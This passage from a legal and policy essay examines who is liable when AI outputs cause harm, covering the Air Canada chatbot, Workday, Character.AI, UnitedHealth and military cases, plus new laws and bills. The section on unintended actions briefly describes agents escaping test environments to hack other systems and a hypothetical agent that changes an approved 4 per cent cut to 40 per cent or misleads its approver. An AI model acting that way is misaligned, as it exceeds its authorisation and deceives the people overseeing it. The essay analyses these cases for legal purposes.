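An organisation can't use the expert defence when the output is its own statement to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

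Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this meant treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

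The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is persuasive. It also avoids the problem in Joseph Pintarich's case. He relied on a tax office letter that no official had read, and lost because he couldn't show that the office had made a decision. Moffatt only had to show that the airline had carelessly told him something false, so it didn't matter whether anyone at Air Canada had thought about his fare.

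### Workday as the employer's agent

When one company supplies the software and another uses it, each can say the other is responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform of the American company Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The legal basis, as Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, is that American laws against discrimination at work cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, so a supplier may be liable if employers delegated part of their hiring to it.

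In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it. She found that, on his account, Workday was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, where the spreadsheet's maker supplies only a tool and the employer alone is responsible for its use.

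Chang supports this result and proposes a test based on how much weight the supplier's output carries. If software rejects people before a recruiter sees them, its supplier is an agent. If a recruiter reviews its recommendations, the supplier is an agent only if recruiters in practice approve almost all of them. This is a good way to distinguish a tool from a delegated decision, but it fits less well with ordinary agency law, in which the principal controls the agent, because employers can't inspect Workday's models. Chang replies that employers keep a right of control, since they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. But customers have these powers over almost any online software, so the test has to depend mainly on the weight of the output.

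The test creates a problem for Mobley, however. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let applicants over forty bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss newer claims under California law and disability law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

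Chang's test partly supports this argument, because recruiters at one company may follow nearly every recommendation while those at another ignore them. But few people would sue separately over one failed application, so if Workday wins on this point, it could escape most of the claims without proving that recruiters used their own judgement. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they are challenging the scoring itself, which is common to all these employers. Judge Lin took this approach in 2025, when she defined the group by a shared policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

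Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the challenged features and nearly 500 that didn't. This proves little, since most applications fail whether or not an employer uses the features. A useful comparison would show whether older or Black applicants did worse, relative to others, at employers that used the features than at those that didn't. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

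### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom guide

Makers of products often have to pay for injuries from defects even if they took care. Courts have long had to decide whether this rule applies to information. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The pilots had a chart from Jeppesen, a company that turns government data on approach procedures into diagrams. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side, in two drawings that seemed to use the same scale but actually differed by a factor of five. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court accepted that the chart was a defective product, although its figures were correct.

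In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after relying on it to choose wild mushrooms and becoming so ill that they needed liver transplants. The same court ruled against them. It held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one.

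This comparison is not entirely convincing, since people use a mushroom guide much as pilots use a chart, to match what they see to an answer. The court's stronger reason was that publishers who had to pay for every error might stop printing useful books. An app that photographs a mushroom and displays "edible" seems closer to the chart, because it makes a specific finding for immediate use. The court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

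*Jeppesen* is especially relevant to decision support because the company was liable for a misleading display even though its data was correct. A screen that shows a nine-day-old sighting in the same way as a fresh one has a similar fault. The court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), where it upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that faithfully reproduced a faulty government procedure. By that reasoning, a developer couldn't always excuse a harmful output by blaming its data supplier. The tenant would still gain little, because product liability normally covers injury and property damage, not the loss of a benefit payment.

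### Chatbots and the speech defence

Chatbots produce text for one person at a time, so they resemble both a product and a book. The leading American case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company moved to dismiss the case on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. It cited failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games (George Mason University slides, 2026).

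Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction allowed the case to proceed without overruling *Winter*, but it will be hard to apply because a design that encourages a child to become dependent on a chatbot works through what the chatbot writes.

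The judge decided only that the company hadn't yet shown that the chatbot's outputs were speech. She also let it rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, so it could have raised the defence again later. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported the claim, exaggerates the ruling when it says that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. The free-speech group FIRE dismisses the ruling too quickly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calling the judge's analysis cursory. FIRE has a point about users, because a person can have a right to read something even if no human wrote it, but that doesn't show that a company may sell any design it likes to children.

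No appeals court resolved the question in this case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability.

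Other companies are still contesting both parts of Conway's ruling. In May 2026 Google asked a court in California to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. If courts disagree with her, claimants may have to show that a chatbot incited violence. AEI, a Washington think tank, expects this would defeat most claims, including those in negligence.

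Companies can also win without the First Amendment. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. According to Knowing Machines, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that make users responsible for outputs. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Chang notes that the journalist recognised the claim as false within about an hour and a half.

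Calling the AI a tool was accurate in that case, because the user was a professional who could check the claim and did. It is much less accurate when a user seeks help because he doesn't know the answer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If OpenAI replies that he made the decision, it will be blaming him for trusting the advice.

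### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

An organisation may also admit using an output but say it was only one of many inputs. The American insurer UnitedHealth makes this argument about nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the company in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and families on what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

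Reporters at the health news site STAT had found that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If their report is true, the prediction mattered far more than the word "guide" implies.

The families also say that more than 90 per cent of the denials were wrong, because patients won that share of their appeals. But they add that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, because people with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. Still, if nine in ten appeals succeeded, UnitedHealth had good reason to check a sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

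In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed to evidence-gathering. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's rules. An insurer that tells customers that humans make these decisions may therefore have to prove that they do or pay the benefits.

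American courts and regulators have seen a similar defence before. From the late 1990s, many insurers used a program called Colossus to value injury claims. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) reports that insurers described the program as advisory, but litigation and investigations found that it often put strong pressure on settlements. It distinguishes software that assists a decision from software that in effect replaces it because human review is only nominal. The article's author represents injured people, so he has an interest in broad liability for companies, but he relies on an established rule that another person's later act doesn't release a careless party if that act was foreseeable. An insurer that makes it hard for staff to reject a recommendation can hardly claim that their approval was unforeseeable.

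### Military suppliers and the USS Vincennes

Companies that supply the armed forces have defences that Workday and UnitedHealth lack. The main one comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government didn't.

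The reasoning is that a supplier shouldn't be liable for a choice the government made. For AI, the difficult condition is precise specifications. An army may specify how accurately software must identify command posts, but it doesn't specify how a trained model should classify each building. The supplier has a good defence if officers knowingly approved a design that ignores the age of evidence, but a much weaker one if its own engineers introduced the fault in an update that nobody in the army reviewed. The White House's 2026 rule that the government must approve material changes may therefore protect soldiers and also suppliers who disclose the faults they know about.

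In the United States, wartime immunity is a further obstacle for people harmed by a military attack. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and several companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims. Congress has kept the government's immunity for claims arising from combat "during time of war", and the court held that this covered the undeclared conflict in the Gulf. It also protected the suppliers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct force in authorised combat.

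The court said that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately, so it did not have to decide whether the crew had received misleading information from Aegis or had misread it. Crootof still disagrees with Kahn and colleagues on that question. The families in Minab would face the same obstacle in an American court. They would also face a second one, because the law that allows claims against the government excludes claims that arise in foreign countries. Courts have since disagreed about how far the protection extends to contractors who did something the armed forces had not authorised. A supplier whose software had worked as the army ordered would face little risk of liability in those courts.

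Some of this protection is justified, because soldiers can't stop in a battle to consider who might sue. But the engineers who designed Aegis worked in offices, years before the attack, and had time to take care. Protecting them too removes a reason to test how a display will look to a frightened crew. The relatives of those killed on Flight 655 did eventually receive compensation through diplomacy. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay them US$61.8 million to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, without accepting legal liability.

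## New and proposed liability rules

The settlement over Flight 655 compensated the victims' relatives without establishing who had been at fault. Lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington are now writing liability rules for AI, mostly with civilian products in mind. Many of these rules target systems that act alone. When a human has approved the AI's recommendation, some of the rules would work just as well and others would be much less effective. The drafters of one rule deliberately excluded such cases.

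### The excuse California forbids

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Air Canada came close to this argument when it treated its chatbot as responsible for its own actions. The law's author was thinking of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

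The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still deny that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

The opposite excuse, that the software didn't act at all, is still available. The developer of the city's software can make it by saying that a caseworker decided to cut the benefit. Legally, this is an argument about causation and the caseworker's share of the fault, and AB 316 expressly allows defendants to argue both. The law may make the argument more common, because a defendant who can't blame the machine will look for a person to blame, and the caseworker accepted the letter. California juries divide fault by percentages, and each defendant pays only its own percentage of damages for distress and similar losses, so the developer could pay less if the jury assigns more of the fault to the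 caseworker.

The ban applies to the developer, the city and the caseworker, so none of them can defeat a claim just by blaming the software. But it creates no new duty to compensate anyone, so the tenant gets nothing if all three took reasonable care.

The city could also defend itself under California law, which protects public employees and their employers from liability for discretionary policy choices, though courts generally don't extend this protection to routine work. The city would want to argue that the threshold for drafting letters was policy and the caseworker's click was routine. If a court agreed, nobody could sue over the threshold, even though it was the choice that affected the most tenants.

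### Europe's rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people may reasonably expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and whether it keeps learning after the sale. Manufacturers are also liable for faults they introduce through updates.

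The directive makes it easier to prove a claim against a company that holds most of the evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that a proven defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

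Suppose that software misses a brain tumour, a doctor accepts the result, and the delay injures the patient. Under Article 13, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor made the decision, because a third party's act or omission doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability for damage that its defective product also caused. The manufacturer has to pay the patient and can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, so someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice without consulting a doctor could receive less.

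Human approval can still help the manufacturer in two ways. If the doctor had already ruled out a tumour before seeing the software's result, the software may have changed nothing, and the patient can't show that it caused the harm. The manufacturer could also argue that its instructions require a doctor to check every result, so nobody should expect the software to be safe without that check. But courts have to consider foreseeable use, which weakens the second argument. A manufacturer can hardly claim that it didn't foresee doctors abandoning correct diagnoses, because the experiments have shown them doing so.

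It could also argue that a recommendation is information, which the directive's introductory text excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas diagnostic software produces the advice itself, so a fault in how it does this is probably better treated as a fault in the software. Courts have yet to apply the new directive to such a case.

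These rules offer the tenant little. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not lost money. He would have a claim only if losing his flat had made him ill. The family's deaths are a kind of harm the directive covers, but their relatives would have to persuade a court that European law applies to a bombing that probably took place outside Europe.

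### The directive that left advice out

The European Commission's September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have covered claims against careless users as well as developers. Under its main provision, a court would presume that the defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the harm.

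The tenant could show that the city had broken a duty to use accurate data and that a stranger's wages had produced the draft letter, but the proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which an AI system "only provided information or advice" that a human considered before acting. The drafters reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act in the ordinary way, so the claimant doesn't need special help.

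They were right that the caseworker's click led to the cut, which nobody disputes. But to bring a claim against the developer or the managers, the tenant would have to find out why the software matched records by name alone, who knew about it, and whether a different design would have avoided the error. This is just as hard to prove as if the software had cut the benefit by itself. The exclusion would also have given the city a reason to keep a person in the process for show. A court might have refused to apply it because the caseworker didn't really consider anything, but the tenant would have had to prove that too.

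The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for European legislation on AI liability and talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. A revived proposal should drop the exclusion for advice or limit it to cases where the defendant can show that the human review was real.

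### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. It is much better for the tenant than the European directive because it covers software that makes or facilitates "recommendations" and includes financial injury among the harms it lists.

The bill gives claimants four ways to hold a developer liable:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
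- It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system that proved false.
- It sold a system so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous, in which case its own care is no defence.

In each case the claimant must prove that the failure was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach liability to it. A foreseeable later act doesn't release a careless party, so a caseworker's approval is unlikely to break the link between the failure and the harm when the developer sold the software expecting caseworkers to approve its recommendations. To win on careless design, the tenant would normally also have to describe a reasonable alternative, and he could describe software that compares dates of birth as well as names.

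The bill puts much less liability on deployers. The city would be liable only if it had substantially modified the software or intentionally misused it, and using it as the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court must dismiss the city on request. The city has to take on the developer's liability only when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A city that gave its caseworkers thirty seconds per letter would therefore usually face no liability under the bill, although the tenant might still sue it for negligence under state law.

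Developers could respond by adding conditions to the description of intended use. If the instructions say that a caseworker must spend ten minutes checking each match against payroll records, a city that knowingly ignores this may be misusing the software. That would be a good result if the developer meant the instruction and designed the product around it. But a developer could also shift its liability to customers by writing a condition it knows no busy office will follow. The bill makes contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, but a demanding instruction isn't obviously such a term. Courts would have to look at how the developer had marketed the software, and whether it had promised savings that a ten-minute check makes impossible.

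The RISE Act, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish details such as their training data, test results and known failures. According to VentureBeat, developers would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of finding a new flaw, while doctors and lawyers would remain liable for their use of AI. The bill therefore treats AI as a tool and holds the professional responsible for how it is used. That is reasonable when a lawyer files a brief without reading it, but not when a hospital gives a doctor no time to read the published list of failures.

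The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, has published model bills for state legislatures. According to the institute's summary of its product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026), developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, and they then divide it according to their actual contributions. The bill would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto its business customers. For recommendations, this works better than the AI LEAD Act because the city and the developer would both stay in the case, and the tenant wouldn't first have to establish whose fault mattered more.

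### Unintended actions

By the autumn of 2026, American politicians of both parties wanted to make AI developers pay for harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this approach to lead to disputes over who pays.

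Most of the recent proposals concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

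The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of these proposals. Its sponsors published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

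A recommendation that a human adopts is hard to fit under the rule as described in that summary. The tenant is a third party, but the city acted against him, and the software only proposed the action. The cut was also intended in the obvious sense, since the caseworker meant to make it. The rule is a much better fit for the incidents that worry the sponsors. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs speaks of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

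Some approved acts might still be covered. For example, an agent might show the caseworker a letter cutting the benefit by 4 per cent and, once he accepts it, enter 40 per cent in the payment system. He did not approve the cut the agent made. The outcome is less clear if the agent did exactly what he approved after misleading him about the evidence. Much depends on how the final text defines an action. Congress could cover advice explicitly, as the Future of Life Institute's model strict-liability bill (2026) does by defining a model's outputs as "predictions, recommendations, decisions, or actions". Under that bill, victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, and human approval would be no defence. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, which excludes the tenant's eviction and probably the bombing of one family.

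The SAFE AI Act focuses on actions and so largely leaves out advice, much as the rules on autonomous weapons do. A general duty to prevent foreseeable harm would cover advice, since it is foreseeable that people will follow it. According to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would place such a duty on both developers and deployers.

### One decision by a human and a machine

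All these rules require someone to separate what the software did from what the human did. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner argue in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this is sometimes impossible, and that the law should then stop trying. They propose a separate regime for each of three situations:

| Situation | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
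| Software acts for someone by itself | A program buys shares for a client | The person or firm it acts for, as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes |
| A human and software produce a decision together | A caseworker accepts the city's draft letters | The enterprise behind the combination |
| Many systems interact and nobody can say which was at fault | Trading programs set off a market crash | A fund to which the industry contributes |

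The middle regime applies to recommendations. The court would ask whether the benefits office, meaning its staff, software and procedures together, had wrongly cut the tenant's benefit. It wouldn't have to decide whether the mistake lay in the software's score or the staff member's click. The enterprise would pay, and its members, including the developer, could divide the cost among themselves. The city would have no reason to keep a human in the process as a shield against liability, since that person would be part of the liable enterprise.

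It is hard to draw the line between working with software and deciding jointly with it. If the caseworker ignores the draft, calls the payroll company and cuts the benefit because of what he hears, he has made an ordinary human decision, and the developer shouldn't have to share the cost. Drawing that line takes the same evidence about time, access and rejection rates as applying the laws on automated decisions. Less depends on the answer here, though, because the city pays the tenant either way and the evidence only affects how the city and the developer split the cost.

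Beckers and Teubner's first regime gives software a limited legal status, so that the law can attribute its mistakes to the person it acts for. Full legal personhood would go much further. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. A robot has only the money somebody gives it, so the useful part of this idea is the insurance or fund behind the robot, which can exist without personhood. Bryson's warning about shell companies seems right for recommendations, where personhood would do harm. A victim already has a human and an organisation to sue, and the developer could say that its legally separate adviser had made the mistake and had only a small fund to pay for it.

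The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht, who studies decisions to go to war, proposes "proxy responsibility", in which an actor takes responsibility for decisions by another actor or an AI system that cannot bear that responsibility itself. An AI oversight body would be part of the decision process, so that identifiable individuals could be held responsible.

This resembles the "blank check" of Champagne and Tonkens, in which someone of high standing volunteers to take the blame, but an oversight body could deserve the blame more than a volunteer would. Suppose that such a body had to approve the officer's software, saw every test report, and could order the army to stop using it. If its members knew that the software ignored the age of evidence and let the army keep using it, they would meet the conditions of control and knowledge far better than she did. Without those powers, they would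 be scapegoats. The body's responsibility shouldn't excuse everyone else. The officer would still answer for ignoring a warning on her own screen, and the general for the three minutes.

### Compensation for accidents of war

Crootof points out that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for civilians harmed by accident in war. Even if a court convicts someone of a war crime or holds a state responsible for breaking the law, the injured civilians may receive no money.

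In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Crootof argued that states should answer for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. That proposal would not have covered the officer's strike, because a person approved it. Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. Under this broader version, liability would not depend on whether a person, a database or a model put the building on the list. The proposal amounts to strict liability, since the relatives wouldn't have to show that anyone had been careless.

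Opponents can say that such a rule would put a price on civilian lives, and that a rich army would simply pay it. This danger is real, but the price is now usually close to zero. Congress allows the Pentagon to spend up to US$3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians, and the Pentagon has used little of it. A more practical worry is that an enemy could hide its forces in homes and schools to make each attack more expensive. A treaty could require a defender that did this to pay part of the compensation, though proving it would often be difficult.

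The worst problem is concealment, because a state that has to pay for every mistake it admits has a new reason not to admit any. Even without such a rule, the Pentagon has withheld its findings on the school at Minab. The European directive suggests a partial answer. An international claims body could presume that a state carried out a strike if the state refused to disclose its records.

States that often fight wars are unlikely to agree to this soon. The United Nations paid about US$52 billion to people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which shows that an international body can handle war claims on that scale. But the Security Council imposed the scheme on a defeated country and funded it from that country's oil revenues, so it is poor evidence that a powerful state would accept one voluntarily.

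### Four rules for the tenant and the family

The rules above combine a few basic choices about who pays and what a victim has to show. Four of them give very different results in the two invented cases:

| Rule | Who pays | What the tenant must prove | What the family's relatives must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| User negligence | The city or the state, as employer of the careless person | Someone in the office was careless, and care would have prevented the cut | Someone in the army was careless, and care would have prevented the strike |
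| Deployer strict liability | The city or the state | The city acted on a wrong recommendation | The army acted on a wrong recommendation |
| Developer product liability | The developer | The name matching was defective and caused the loss | The treatment of old evidence was defective and caused the deaths |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who contributes to the fund | The cut was wrong | The strike killed civilians |

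A negligence rule would probably help the tenant, because the caseworker could have compared dates of birth if he had access to them, and if he didn't, his managers were careless. It would help the relatives much less. Officers in the cell could do little in three minutes, so the relatives would have to challenge the general's decisions, which they know nothing about, and American courts would refuse to hear the claim. The rule encourages approvers to record their checks, which is useful if they have time to make any. If they don't, it gives them another reason to agree with the software.

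For deployers, negligence and strict liability differ less in theory than in practice. At the benefits agency with 1,000 recommendations a day, ten reviewers let 18 or 19 errors through each day, and 21 reviewers would let six through. Suppose a reviewer costs €300 a day and a wrongful cut costs the claimant €2,000. Eleven more reviewers would cost €3,300 a day and prevent about €25,000 of harm. An agency that has to pay for every error will hire them. A court that applies the American judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence will find it careless not to hire them, because they cost less than the harm they would prevent. But to prove negligence, the tenant has to find these figures in the agency's files, while under strict liability he only has to show that the wages weren't his.

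Both calculations assume that everyone who suffers a wrongful cut makes a claim. If only one in ten does, the agency spends €3,300 on wages for extra reviewers to save about €2,500 in compensation, so it saves money by leaving the errors alone. Far fewer than one in ten UnitedHealth patients challenged their denials. Strict liability therefore also needs a duty to look for other victims once a fault is discovered, and to pay them without waiting for them to sue.

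Armies respond to strict liability less predictably. The treasury would pay the relatives, and the general who chose three minutes per entry might bear none of the cost. The rule would influence him more if the money came from his own command's budget, though this would also give him a stronger reason to deny that the strike was his.

Product liability puts the cost on the developer, who can remove a fault for every user at once. One change to the matching software would protect claimants in every city that uses it, and adding a date beside each map pin would help every targeting cell. But the developer can't make the city hire reviewers or make the general allow more time. If only the developer is liable, deployers have little reason to do either, and the developer has a reason to write terms of use that nobody can follow.

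A fund pays fastest because nobody has to argue about fault or defects. But if contributions are fixed, it gives nobody an incentive to take more care. Contributions that rise with each deployer's and developer's record of errors would fix much of this. A fund's staff would also see all the claims together. An office that receives fifty claims about men who share a name will suspect the software, whereas fifty courts hearing one claim each may think each tenant was unlucky.

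The best arrangement for the tenant is probably strict liability for the city, which could then recover money from the developer if the software was defective. The city chose the supplier, set the threshold, decided how hard it should be to reject a letter, and holds the records. The tenant would have one body to claim from, and the city and the developer could argue about their shares without involving him. The same reasoning supports making the state liable to the relatives, preferably through an independently run fund so that the state doesn't judge claims against itself.
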